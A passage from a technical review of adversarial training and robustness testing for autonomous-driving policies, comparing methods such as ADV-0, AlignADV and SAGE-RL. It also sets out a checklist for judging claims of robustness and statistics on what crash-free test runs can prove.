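| 3 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 1 |

In the experiments, policies did best with a temperature of 0.1. They did worse when the rule always chose the most damaging candidate, probably because the attacks overwhelmed them early in training. A temperature of 5 made the choice too random to expose weaknesses.

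A temperature of 0.1 appears to add too little randomness to keep the attacks varied, contrary to the paper's claim. At this temperature, lowering the return by an extra half point makes an attack about 150 times as likely to be chosen, and the policies' returns in these tests average 40 to 50. Unless the code rescales the returns, the rule will almost always choose the candidate with the lowest estimated return, except when several estimates are nearly equal. Anyone reproducing the method would need to know the scale of the returns before copying the temperature.

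### Estimating a return without driving

Simulating all 32 candidates would be slow, so ADV-0 stores the policy's five most recent paths in each scene and checks where a candidate would cross them. If it has no stored path for a scene, it first runs the policy once in the recorded traffic. A stored path scores 1 point per metre of progress and 10 for reaching the destination. A collision or leaving the road subtracts 10 points and ends the scoring.

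Suppose all five stored paths cover 60 metres and arrive, so each is worth 70. A candidate that touches none of them gets an estimate of 70. Another candidate hits two of them after 30 metres, which reduces each of those two to 30 − 10 = 20, so its estimate is (3 × 70 + 2 × 20)/5 = 50.

The stored paths do not change in response to the candidate. As the paper describes the calculation, a candidate can therefore lower the estimate only by colliding with a stored path, and earlier collisions lower it more. Candidates that miss every stored path all get the same estimate, and these ties may supply some of the randomness that the temperature does not.

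This estimate is a crude substitute for real driving, but it ranks the candidates fairly well. In a test with 12,800 simulated drives, it correctly ordered 80% of the pairs whose true returns differed by more than 5, and it found the worst of 32 candidates 61% of the time. The policy's return was 43.2 with a randomly chosen candidate, 29.9 with the candidate that had the lowest estimate, and 27.6 with the truly worst one. Compared with random choice, choosing by the estimate therefore achieved about 85% of the possible reduction in return.

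### Teaching the generator by comparison

ADV-0 also updates the generator, so that rare but effective attacks appear among the candidates more often. It uses a preference-learning technique first developed for tuning language models to people's choices, rather than ordinary reinforcement learning, which the paper describes as too unstable for whole paths. For each pair of candidates in a scene, the one with the lower estimated return is preferred. Training raises the generator's probability for the preferred path relative to the other, and measures both against a frozen copy of the original generator to keep the traffic natural.

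A pair counts only if their estimated returns differ by more than 5 and the paths are more than 2 metres apart. Of the three candidates above, only the pair with returns of 8 and 2 would qualify. This removes comparisons in which the crude estimate might easily be wrong. Without the minimum difference in return, the final policies crashed slightly more often, in 25.5% of test drives instead of 24.0%.

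The labels have to be renewed as the policy learns. In a comparison using the learning algorithm TD3, a policy trained with a generator tuned only once, against the initial policy, crashed in 37.8% of drives, compared with 34.4% for training on unaltered recordings and 25.5% for the full method. Training against a fixed adversary also did ARC's followers more harm than good.

If the updated generator had learned the target distribution p* exactly, choosing among its candidates by the same formula would apply the factor exp(−J/τ) a second time, and the resulting attacks would correspond to half the intended temperature. The paper acknowledges that its practical sampling does not exactly match the theoretical distribution, so its naturalness limit is looser than the formula for p* suggests.

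### Results in recorded and altered scenes

The experiments used 500 interactive Waymo scenes in MetaDrive. They combined each way of generating traffic with six reinforcement learning algorithms and five random starts per algorithm. The table gives the percentage of drives in which the policy crashed, averaged over the algorithms. The last column also includes a fifth test, with attacks from another generator.

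| Training traffic | Recorded traffic | CAT attacks | ADV-0 attacks | Rule-based attacks | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| ADV-0, generator not updated | 16.7 | 29.9 | 31.7 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 |

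ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every column, including those for attacks that other methods generated. It also improved driving in ordinary recorded traffic, where many earlier adversarial methods had made it worse. The one exception was with TD3, where ADV-0's policies crashed in 18.7% of ordinary scenes, compared with 16.0% for CAT's.

All methods in the comparison trained for the same number of steps, but a run took 5.9 hours with ADV-0 and 4.0 hours with CAT. CAT could therefore have trained almost 50% longer in the time ADV-0 used.

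None of these policies drives well. Even the best crashed in about one ordinary scene in six, while the self-play policy of Cornelisse and colleagues collided in 2.7% of drives among replayed human drivers. The gap is large, although the figures are not directly comparable because the simulators and scenes differ. It is uncertain whether ADV-0 would help a policy that already drove much better.

The method also improved two planners that had learned by imitating recorded drivers. Fine-tuning with ADV-0 cut the crash rate of PlanTF from 35.7% to 26.3% and that of SMART from 39.6% to 30.5%. After fine-tuning, both planners kept less closely to the target speed of 10 metres per second, which the paper describes as a trade-off for more cautious driving.

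Another test used unaltered recordings of rare, dangerous moments, such as abrupt braking or cars that passed within a second of each other. When the other cars reacted to the policy, ADV-0's policies had a near miss in 63% of scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recordings alone. They also spent 34% of the time in positions where only braking harder than 6 metres per second squared would have prevented a collision, compared with 45% and 70%.

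These results are the closest to real danger, but they omit the crash rate. A near miss means coming close without colliding, so a policy could improve that figure by crashing more. The time spent in near-hopeless positions is better evidence because a policy cannot lower it that way. The categories are also small, with between 16 and 37 scenes each if their stated shares refer to the study's 500 scenes.

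### What the two proofs assume

ADV-0 proves that training converges to a Nash equilibrium and derives a lower bound on the policy's return in real traffic. The convergence proof assumes exact optimisation and bounded rewards, and it describes a slightly different game from the one used in training. In the proof, the policy maximises a value that includes the penalty for unnatural traffic, whereas the method trains the policy on its ordinary reward. The proof also lets the adversary choose a new distribution at every step, rather than once per scene as in the method. The proof therefore supports the design of the adversary but does not guarantee that a training run will converge.

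The lower bound has the form

return in real traffic ≥ return against the adversary − √2 × γ × V / (1 − γ) × √KL,

where V is the largest possible return and KL is the adversary's average divergence from the frozen traffic model. The proof treats the frozen traffic model as an accurate description of real traffic. For rare events this is the very point in doubt, because the recordings contain so few of them.

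The bound is also too loose to be useful at realistic values. With a discount factor of 0.99, the coefficient of V√KL is 140. The paper reports a KL drift of 0.27 after two million steps. If this is the same divergence, the bound guarantees only that the real return is no worse than the adversarial return minus 73V. No return can be lower than −V, so this rules out nothing. The divergence would have to be below about 0.0002 before the bound could rule anything out. The bound explains why a designer would want a strong adversary that stays close to natural traffic, but it does not guarantee that the trained policy is safe.

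### Collisions or the whole reward

In their left-turn study, Fan and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for collisions, reasoning that an adversary rewarded for lowering the total return might just slow the car down. The ADV-0 paper takes the opposite position, arguing that an adversary rewarded only for collisions becomes too aggressive and misses other failures, such as leaving the road or stalling at a junction, so the policy learns to avoid a few kinds of crash and stays weak elsewhere.

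The two goals can favour different attacks in the same scene. For example, a policy might normally cover 60 metres and arrive, for a return of 70 under ADV-0's simplified scoring. One car could block the lane so that the policy stops after 10 metres without a collision, for a return of 10. Another could hit the policy's car after 50 metres, for a return of 50 − 10 = 40. An adversary that targets the whole return would block the lane, while one that seeks collisions would choose the crash even though it reduces the return less.

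ADV-0's quick estimate would also select the first attack, even though it counts only collisions. The stored paths would all hit the blocking car after 10 metres, so the estimate would register a very early crash. In the actual drive, the policy has time to brake, leaving the car stalled. This may be how an estimate based on collisions also selects attacks that cause other kinds of failure.

The paper tested both goals against policies that could react. The table shows the results when each rule chose the attack from the same kind of candidates. A higher realism penalty means less natural driving.

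| Attack chosen by | Policy's return | Crashes (%) | Other failures (%) | Realism penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 43.2 | 31 | 7 | 9.8 |
| Collisions only | 34.6 | 57 | 8 | 12.0 |
| Estimated whole return | 29.9 | 51 | 21 | 11.4 |
| True whole return | 27.6 | 54 | 23 | 11.5 |

Rewarding the adversary only for collisions produces slightly more of them but finds far fewer failures of other kinds. In these results, an adversary with the broader goal still caused crashes in about half of all drives, which goes against the concern that it would stop causing them.

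When the preference labels reflected only collisions, the final policies crashed in 27.0% of test drives and had an average return of 42.8. Using the usual estimate of return, which reflects more than collisions, lowered the crash rate to 24.0% and raised the average return to 46.1, even though the resulting attacks caused slightly fewer crashes. Replacing the estimate with true returns from full simulation lowered the crash rate only to 23.7%, so a better estimate would help little.

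This is reasonable evidence for the broader goal in recorded traffic, but it does not refute Fan and colleagues, because the result depends on the size of the crash penalty. In ADV-0, a policy that crashes scores 10 points less than one that stops at the same point, a difference equal to the reward for ten metres of progress. In the left-turn study the difference was only 1 point, little more than the reward for one step at normal speed. Raising the crash penalty moves the broader goal towards the narrower one. A designer who chooses the whole return should therefore check that a crash lowers it clearly more than a long delay does.

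Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, question both sides' assumption that collision rates and lost return show how useful a scene is for training. These measure how badly the policy does in a scene now, which need not match how much it will learn there. They say CAT may drift towards worst cases for this reason. Their alternative trains copies of the policy on competing mixtures of scenes, tests each copy after a fixed amount of training, and keeps the best. The next round recombines the successful mixtures and starts from the trained copies, much as Lamarck thought animals passed on acquired traits.

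Ye and colleagues report that this cut the loss of performance by up to 25% relative to a baseline. A simpler fixed schedule, based on the winning mixtures, changes the type of challenge from stage to stage and cut the loss by 19%. The full search directly measures how useful each mixture is for training, but it has to train a policy for every mixture, so it needs far more computation than scoring paths by collisions or returns.

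### Attacks that a good driver could survive

Mei and colleagues still train the adversary to cause collisions, but they require each scene to be solvable so that the policy does not become overly cautious. They argue that limiting the adversary to natural behavior does not ensure solvability, because a car can behave plausibly and still leave the policy no way to avoid a collision.

Their method, AlignADV, tests solvability with a rule-based expert driver. The expert has access to the future paths of all other cars. It brakes to avoid collisions ahead or to the side, and accelerates away from cars about to hit it from behind if the road ahead is clear. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. Mei and colleagues then tune the path generator by preference learning, as in ADV-0, but rank solvable attacks above unsolvable ones.

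The test can err in both directions. The expert may escape only because it has information about the future, in which case no real driver could have done the same. The expert may also fail where a more skilful driver would have escaped, so the method may discard useful training scenarios.

A second part of AlignADV chooses which scenes the policy trains on. It records the policy's actions in 149 standard situations as a compact description of how the policy currently drives. From this description and the policy's intended actions in a scene, a separate network predicts the chance p that the policy will succeed there. The scene then receives a weight of 1 − p, so a scene with a predicted success rate of 50% comes up five times as often as one with 90%. Scenes with no chance of success get the highest weight, which would waste much of the training if many scenes were unsolvable.

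Mei and colleagues trained policies with TD3 on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others. The first two numerical columns give crash rates and the last two give the share of the route completed, all in per cent.

| Training | Crashes, normal | Crashes, attacked | Route, normal | Route, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.7 | 40.3 | 73.7 | 65.8 |
| CAT | 16.0 | 35.8 | 75.7 | 67.7 |
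| Solvable attacks | 14.8 | 33.3 | 77.8 | 70.1 |
| Solvable attacks, scenes chosen by prediction | 11.8 | 31.4 | 79.3 | 71.7 |

The full method also needed 41% fewer steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%. Choosing scenes by the policy's past results reduced the number of steps by only 4%, so predicting the policy's current ability seems worthwhile.

The evidence about unsolvable attacks is weaker. The original generator's candidates were already solvable in 96% of cases, and tuning raised this to 99.9%. Unsolvable paths may have been more common among the attacks CAT selected, because it selects for likely collisions, but the study does not report their share. The switch to solvable attacks lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 percentage points, which is about one test scene in 98 and less than the variation between training runs. Choosing scenes by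 prediction lowered it by a further 3 points.

The results also do not show that CAT made policies timid. A timid policy should get less far along its route, yet CAT's policies got slightly further than those trained on recorded traffic. In ADV-0's tests, CAT also raised route completion in ordinary traffic, from 69% to 72%. However, a crash also cuts a drive short, so a policy could slow down and still get further by crashing less. Comparing speeds in uneventful scenes would test the claim directly, but Mei and colleagues do not report such a comparison. It is still plausible that unsolvable attacks waste training, but the argument for excluding them relies more on the reasoning than on these figures.

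### Handing over to an expert at the dangerous moment

Another way to keep hard scenes from overwhelming a policy is to help the policy rather than change the attacks. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) present SAGE-RL, a method in which an expert takes over whenever danger seems likely and the policy then learns to imitate what the expert did.

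A group of networks predicts what will happen next, how likely a safety violation is, and how uncertain that prediction is. Hu and colleagues combine the last two into a signal they call fear:

F = β × predicted danger + (1 − β) × uncertainty.

A second signal, curiosity, measures how far the prediction was from what happened. Higher curiosity lowers the level of fear at which the expert takes over. If β is 0.5, the predicted danger is 0.4 and the uncertainty is 0.2, then fear, F, is 0.3. With a threshold that can range from 0.2 to 0.6, the policy might keep control in a familiar scene, where the threshold is 0.5, but lose it in a very unfamiliar one, where the threshold is 0.2. Once the expert takes over, it keeps control for a short time to avoid rapid switching.

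The policy copies each expert action with a weight of exp(Q_expert − Q_policy), where the two values are the estimated returns of the expert's action and the policy's own. An expert action estimated to be 1 point better than the policy's has a weight of 2.7, and one estimated to be 1 point worse has a weight of 0.37. A poor expert therefore has less influence if the value estimates are right.

For the tests with recorded traffic, Hu and colleagues used CAT's approach to alter Waymo scenes, with 400 scenes for training and 100 for testing. The expert was a separately trained reinforcement learning policy and did not assist during the final tests. FNI-RL, one of the compared methods, also learns to predict danger. The results below are for the test scenes.

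| Method | Collisions, normal (%) | Collisions, attacked (%) | Success, attacked (%) | Speed, attacked (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2 | 43.8 | 46.8 | 8.38 |
| TD3 | 20.6 | 46.6 | 44.0 | 8.52 |
| FNI-RL | 12.4 | 29.0 | 63.8 | 8.07 |
| SAGE-RL | 8.8 | 13.2 | 79.6 | 7.94 |

SAGE-RL cut collisions under attack by 70% compared with SAC while driving only 5% more slowly. CAT, ADV-0 and AlignADV achieved much smaller improvements over training on recorded traffic, but the set-ups differ, so the results can't be compared directly.

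Part of the improvement may come from the reward. As printed, it gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 1 for a collision but 10 for leaving the road. It therefore gave SAC and TD3 little direct incentive to avoid other cars, whereas SAGE-RL also learned from a separate safety cost and gave any violation a large negative value. FNI-RL is a fairer comparison because it is also designed to avoid predicted danger. SAGE-RL still had fewer than half as many collisions as FNI-RL under attack.

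The expert's role is harder to judge, because Hu and colleagues do not report how often the expert crashed when driving alone, and the Waymo tests include no method that only imitates an expert. A smaller experiment with a real ground robot includes one, HG-DAgger, which imitates human corrections. In 80 runs per method through four indoor obstacle courses, the robot reached its goal 80 times with the new method, 70 times with HG-DAgger and 47 times with SAC. Expert corrections alone, without the fear and curiosity signals, therefore gave most of the gain over SAC on those courses.

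Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fear may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual, so the expert may step in too late or for no reason. Help would also matter most in those conditions. The method also needs an expert that can handle the attack, which for the rarest dangers may be as hard to obtain as a safe policy.

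## Testing whether the trained policy is robust

A lower crash rate after adversarial training does not always mean the policy is more robust. The policy may have learned to handle only one adversary, or to drive so slowly that it rarely gets into danger. Eight checks can help test a claim of robustness, and most need only the simulator and a copy of the policy.

| Check | Evidence that a study skipped it |
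|---|---|
| Freeze the policy and train new adversaries against it | The only attacker in the results is the one from training |
| Tune the attack for each policy and report the worst result | One attack setting for all policies, or only an average over attackers |
| Measure driving without an adversary | Crash rates under attack, but no speeds, headways or completed routes |
| Compare with random disturbances | The only rival policy trained with no disturbance at all |
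| Change the scenario, the vehicle and the type of adversary | Training and test conditions come from the same generator and settings |
| Check that the crashes were avoidable | Crash counts against an adversary with no limits |
| Repeat the training from several random starts | One policy per method |
| Turn the number of drives into a bound on the crash rate | "No crashes", with no upper limit |

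### New adversaries for the finished policy

The first check is the one Littman used on grid soccer. *UACER* (2025), which presents a method for training robust controllers, uses the same check for its final results.

*Adversarial Policies*, a 2020 conference paper by Adam Gleave and colleagues, showed how much a trained adversary can reveal about a policy's weaknesses. In one of the games they studied, a simulated humanoid robot has to run past another. The runner had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. An adversary trained for only 20 million steps won more than 85% of games against it without ever standing up, while an ordinary opponent won 47%. The adversary lay on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the weakness lay in how it responded to what it observed.

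Training the runner against this adversary protected it from that attack, but new adversaries beat it by tripping it up instead. Testing it only against the original adversary would not have revealed this weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in the board game Go. It studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human but had lost to an earlier adversary that captured large ring-shaped groups of its stones. One of the three defences tested closely resembles alternating training. Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary learned to beat the new KataGo. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of its games against the final one, after training with less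 than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. It won less often when KataGo examined more positions per move. The other two defences, training on examples of the attack and switching to a different type of network, also failed against new adversaries.

Defence could be easier in driving than in these games because limits on speed and braking leave an adversarial car few options. ARC's best follower had far fewer collisions with new adversaries than the original policy. But defence could also be harder because driving requires cooperation, and *Adversarial Policies* points out that even the best policy may be exploitable in such settings. The fair test is therefore whether the hardened policy does better than the original when each faces adversaries trained against it.

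In experiments by Tseng and colleagues, new adversaries that continued training from an existing one mostly found variants of its attack. One that started from a much earlier stage of training found a completely different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Testers should therefore train some adversaries from each kind of starting point.

### How hard to attack and which result to report

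A weak attack makes any policy look robust. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained simulated robots with six defences against false observations. They attacked each defence with 432 versions of one learned adversary that differed only in their training settings. The settings that produced the strongest 5% of attackers overlapped little between defences. A tester who tunes the adversary on a policy trained without a defence and reuses the same settings on a defended one will therefore tend to overestimate how much the defence helps.

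Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per policy for their main results. Testing six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task, and few driving studies could run that much computation in a detailed traffic simulator. They also tried random searches of up to 56 settings. With more settings, these came closer to the strongest attack from the full search, but they never found a stronger one.

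The choice of summary figure also matters. Suppose policy A crashes in 1% of drives against 95 attackers and in 90% against another five, while policy B crashes in 6% against all 100. Policy A has the lower average, 5.45% against 6%, but anyone who finds one of the five strong attacks can make A crash 90% of the time. Andam and colleagues found a similar case among their own policies and recommend reporting both the worst result and the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. The worst of 2,328 noisy results will partly reflect bad luck, so the tester should run the strongest attacker again on fresh drives before reporting the result.

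### Two tests with an adversary in another car

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) proposed training an adversary as a standard way to compare driving systems. In the racing simulator TORCS, their adversarial car received a reward of 200 for hitting the car under test, minus the distance between the two. They averaged their results over 100 runs. The trained adversary took 22.4 seconds to hit a driver that used conventional control methods and 51.3 seconds to hit one trained by reinforcement learning. It also needed more training against the learned driver, 890 drives compared with 470.

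Behzadan and Munir conclude that the learned driver withstands direct collisions better. However, the adversary earned a higher return against that driver (15,400 compared with 13,900), and they treat a higher return as a sign of weaker robustness. Testers who use several measures should decide in advance which one they will use to judge robustness.

Kuutti and colleagues object that this adversary had no limits. In the published examples, it approached from behind at high speed, which made the crash extremely difficult to avoid and would have put the adversary at fault. If those examples were typical, the time to collision may partly measure how long the adversary took to catch up.

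Their own test, from 2020, has the adversary drive the car ahead, within limits on speed and braking, a design they later reused in ARC. They tested two policies for the following car, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Each faced five new adversaries in each of four speed ranges, with 2,500 episodes per adversary. In 100,000 episodes, the imitation policy had 11,227 collisions and the reinforcement learning policy had 16. Neither had collided in ten hours of earlier tests with hand-designed manoeuvres. The imitation policy had even looked safer in those tests, because it never followed as closely.

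The two kinds of test involved very different amounts of driving, though. The adversarial episodes add up to more than 8,000 hours. In the speed range the followers had trained on, an adversary needed an average of 563 episodes, or about 47 hours, to cause its first collision with the imitation policy, so ten hours of adversarial testing would probably have found no collisions either.

Testing a good policy takes even longer attacks. In one speed range, the first collision with the reinforcement learning policy came after an average of 2,451 episodes, so a test that stopped at 2,400 might have recorded no collisions. It therefore helps to report how much training a successful attack took as well as how often attacks succeeded.

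Each adversary also tended to settle on a single method. One repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower came close at high acceleration, then braked hard. Another slowed both cars to a low speed, accelerated away, and braked as the follower rushed to catch up. Both exploited the same flaw, but a single run would have shown only one way to trigger it.

### Driving without the adversary

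A policy can avoid nearly every attack by barely interacting with other vehicles. In the ARC study, an unusually long headway showed that one follower was doing this.

In recorded traffic, speed can reveal the same problem. Nie and colleagues tested four kinds of policy in adversarial versions of Waymo scenes.

| Training | Collisions (%) | Route completed (%) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
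| Recorded traffic only | 44 | 62 | 8.77 |
| Rule-based attacks | 33 | 50 | 5.99 |
| CAT | 37 | 58 | 6.85 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 31 | 69 | 8.98 |

Training on rule-based attacks reduced collisions by a quarter, but the policy drove 32% more slowly and covered less of its route. CAT's policy drove 22% more slowly than the one trained on recorded traffic. These slowdowns give some support to Mei and colleagues' claim that such training makes policies timid, although their own figures did not show this. Nie and colleagues' method, which gradually makes attacks more aggressive and frequent, reduced collisions without this drawback, but the test scenes came from the method's own generator.

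These speeds come from attacked scenes, where slowing down may be the right response. The tester should also compare speeds in ordinary traffic, ideally in scenes that every policy completes.

Some failures don't involve a collision. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, tested the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, and counted three kinds of failure: colliding, getting stuck and not completing the journey. They used fuzzing, which makes random changes to a scenario, keeps the versions that come closest to a failure and changes those again. Their 20,635 test cases produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes. They wrote fixes for four of the causes, and the problems from those four disappeared. Causes are harder to trace in a neural network, but a tester can count the same three kinds of failure.

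### Random disturbances as a comparison

Testing a policy against random disturbances shows how many of its failures require a learned adversary. *Adversarial Policies* includes opponents that move at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of the running and sumo games, so the learned adversaries had found specific weaknesses in their opponents there. In a penalty shoot-out, they won 30% to 50% of the time, so part of the learned adversary's success needed no skill. If random lane changes make a driving policy crash about as often as a trained adversary does, the policy has a general problem with unusual traffic.

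The adversarially trained policy should be compared with one trained on random disturbances of the same size and frequency, for the same number of steps. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether an improvement comes from the adversary or simply from practice with disturbances, which takes much less computation than training a second network.

### New scenes, new cars and other kinds of attack

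A policy that withstands new adversaries similar to the one it trained against may still fail against a different kind. Nie and colleagues tested each policy on attacks from other generators. On CAT's attacks, the policy trained with CAT crashed in 29.8% of drives, compared with 45.4% for the policy trained on recorded traffic. On rule-based attacks, the crash rates were 38.9% and 46.1%, so the advantage shrank from 15.6 percentage points to 7.2.

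Andam and colleagues found a larger gap on a simulated two-legged walker. One policy had trained against an adversary that, like IGCARL's, picks a harmful action and then searches for a false observation that will make the policy take it. The policy's return was 5,781 without an attack, 3,737 against the strongest new adversary of the same kind, and 1,624 against an adversary that instead learns how valuable each action is to the policy.

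Tests should also vary the strength of the attack, since Schott and colleagues found that robustness at one strength carries over poorly to others. Tests should vary the vehicle too, because real cars differ from simulated ones in grip, mass and steering delay. Ma's tests with slower steering and different axle positions are a good example.

Testers should hold back whole roads or recordings from training to test the policy on new scenes, because new random starting positions on a familiar road are a much weaker test.

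### Which collisions count

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way in which a driving system could crash. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk at about 11 metres per second. The adversary controls how one or two pedestrians accelerate and how much error the car's sensors make. At each step before a crash it receives

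−log(1 + M),

where M measures how far its action is from what a pedestrian and a sensor would normally do. A crash ends the drive at no further cost. If time runs out without one, the adversary loses 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

The adversary receives a penalty of 0.7 for an action with M = 1 and 2.3 for one with M = 9. Even 100 steps of very unusual behaviour (M = 9) add up to a penalty of only 230, so the adversary scores higher with any crash than with none, and it scores highest with the crash that requires the least unusual behaviour.

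Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with tree search on three versions of the scene. Deep reinforcement learning found crashes that were more likely to occur, and it needed 0.8 to 1 million simulator steps, compared with 1.85 million to 1.6 billion for tree search. They reported that it needed less than 1% as many steps, which is true for two of the versions, but in the easiest one it needed 43%.

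In two of the three scenes, the pedestrian was to blame. Only the other scene exposed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to find more crashes that expose such faults. They used the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules to label each of the car's responses as proper or improper, and rewarded only crashes in which the share of improper responses exceeded a threshold. The original search had mostly found crashes in which the car was not at fault, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. With the new reward, every crash included improper driving, which took up more than a quarter of the time steps in most of them.

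The labels depend on the assumed braking and reaction time. With the values that Corso and colleagues chose, including an instant reaction, a car travelling at 11.17 metres per second needs a gap of 9.1 metres to a pedestrian crossing ahead. A one-second reaction time increases the required gap to 22.4 metres, so a car 15 metres away would no longer be at a safe distance.

The search tended to find the same crash repeatedly, so they also gave it a higher reward for crashes whose paths differed from those already found. A driving study could use the same measure of path difference to check whether 100 crashes reflect 100 separate problems or the same problem repeated.

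A crash should count against the policy if different driving could have prevented it, even if another driver was at fault. When another driver runs a red light, for example, a good policy should still brake if it can. To check whether a crash was avoidable, a tester can go back a few seconds and search for steering and braking that prevents it, with the adversary still free to respond. If the search fails, the tester should try an earlier starting point, because the policy may have already driven into a position where it could not avoid the crash.

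### Repeating the training

Randomness affects a result through three sources: the training of the policy, the training of the adversary and the individual test drives. Running more test drives reduces only the third. Suppose a training method produces a dangerous policy one time in five. With a single training run, there is an 80% chance that a study will miss this, however many test drives it includes. With five runs the chance is 33%, and it takes 14 runs to bring it below 5%.

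The ADV-0 study and Wei and colleagues each trained from five random starts. ARC repeated only the training of the new adversaries, so it measured variation between adversaries but not between followers.

### What zero crashes can prove

Suppose that a policy crashes with probability p in each test drive, and that the drives are independent. It completes n drives without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

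p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

This gives the bound of 0.6% for the 500 lane-change drives. For 200 drives without a crash, as in the left-turn tests of Fan and colleagues, the bound is 1.5%. A single crash in the 500 drives would raise the 0.6% bound to about 0.9%.

Road crash rates are given per mile, so comparing the test result with them requires converting drives to miles. A full lane-change drive covers about 100 metres at the starting speed, so the 500 drives total about 50 kilometres, or 31 miles. The result therefore rules out only crash rates above about one every ten miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, though this is not an official statistic. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy does at least as well would take 3/0.21, or about 14 million, miles without such a crash, which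 is some 230 million lane-change drives.

The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because leaving a simulated road is usually less serious than a crash that causes serious injury, and driving under attack is much more dangerous than ordinary driving. Feng and colleagues could correct for the attacks because they knew how likely each hostile move was in natural traffic. Most adversarial training studies lack these probabilities, so their tests can be used to rank policies but not to estimate how often a policy would crash on a real road.

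Even ranking two policies by crash rate can require many drives. If one policy crashes in 10 of 500 drives and another in 5 of 500, the second has half the observed crash rate. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so the two may be equally safe. If the true rates are 2% and 1%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 2,300 drives per policy.

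### How the main studies compare

The table compares the main driving studies on part of the checklist. "New" marks adversaries that trained against the finished policy. None of these studies reports testing its trained policy in a full-size car.

| Study | Scenario | Test drives | Adversary in the test | Results without an adversary | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Lane change, empty road | 500 per condition | New | None free of disturbances | No |
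| Pan and colleagues | Speedway | Averages per drive | Not retrained for each policy | Catastrophe reward | No |
| Chalaki and colleagues | Roundabout | 18 to 47 per policy | None | Travel time, crashes | 1:25 scale models |
| Kuutti and colleagues (ARC) | Car following | Up to 12,500 per follower | New, five per follower | Headway, collisions | No |
| Sharif and Marijan | T-junction | 50 | Reused from training | Only before retraining | No |
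| Fan and colleagues | Left turn | 200 | Learned, possibly new | Success, speed | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Left turn | 500 for each of five policies | Learned, possibly new | Success, speed | No |
| ADV-0 | Recorded traffic | 30 policies, five kinds of traffic | Its own and other generators | Crashes, route completion | No |
| Mei and colleagues | Recorded traffic | 98 scenes | Generated attacks | Crashes, route completion | No |
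| Hu and colleagues | Recorded traffic | 100 scenes | CAT-style attacks | Collisions | Small ground robot |

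## Why work on driving decisions lags behind work on perception

Security researchers have attacked self-driving cars' perception far more often than their decision-making. In 2022, Shen and colleagues found that over 86% of the work they reviewed targeted perception and none targeted prediction or planning. That count was fair for its time, but it covered only one kind of research, and a good deal of work on driving decisions is published under other names.

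### What the 2022 count covered

Shen and colleagues searched everything that leading venues in security, computer vision, machine learning, AI and robotics published from 2017 to 2021, and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. They kept 53 papers, of which 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented defences; three did both. Attack papers qualified only if they dealt with the kind of AI component that realistic driving systems use and argued that the attack could work on a car. The review excluded papers that altered image files without making that argument.

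Cameras made up 60.0% of the targets and lidar 21.5%. Localisation, which works out the car's position, and end-to-end driving each made up 6.2% or less. These percentages are more consistent with a total of 65 targets than with 53 papers, presumably because a paper that dealt with two components was counted twice.

The count of zero for planning depends partly on how security research is defined. Security research starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. Shen and colleagues classify simulation-based testing as safety research because it has no threat model. By that standard, adaptive stress testing and Wachi's FailMaker would not count as security research, although both search for situations in which a car makes bad decisions.

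Only one of the eight defence papers in the sample relied on adversarial training, and it did so to harden a camera's object detector. During the same years, Ma, Pan, Kuutti and their colleagues all trained driving policies against adversaries. Adversarial training of image networks is a much larger field, but the count excluded most of it because it isn't specific to driving. The 86% therefore describes attacks and is weak evidence that adversarial training of driving policies lags behind.

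### Later counts

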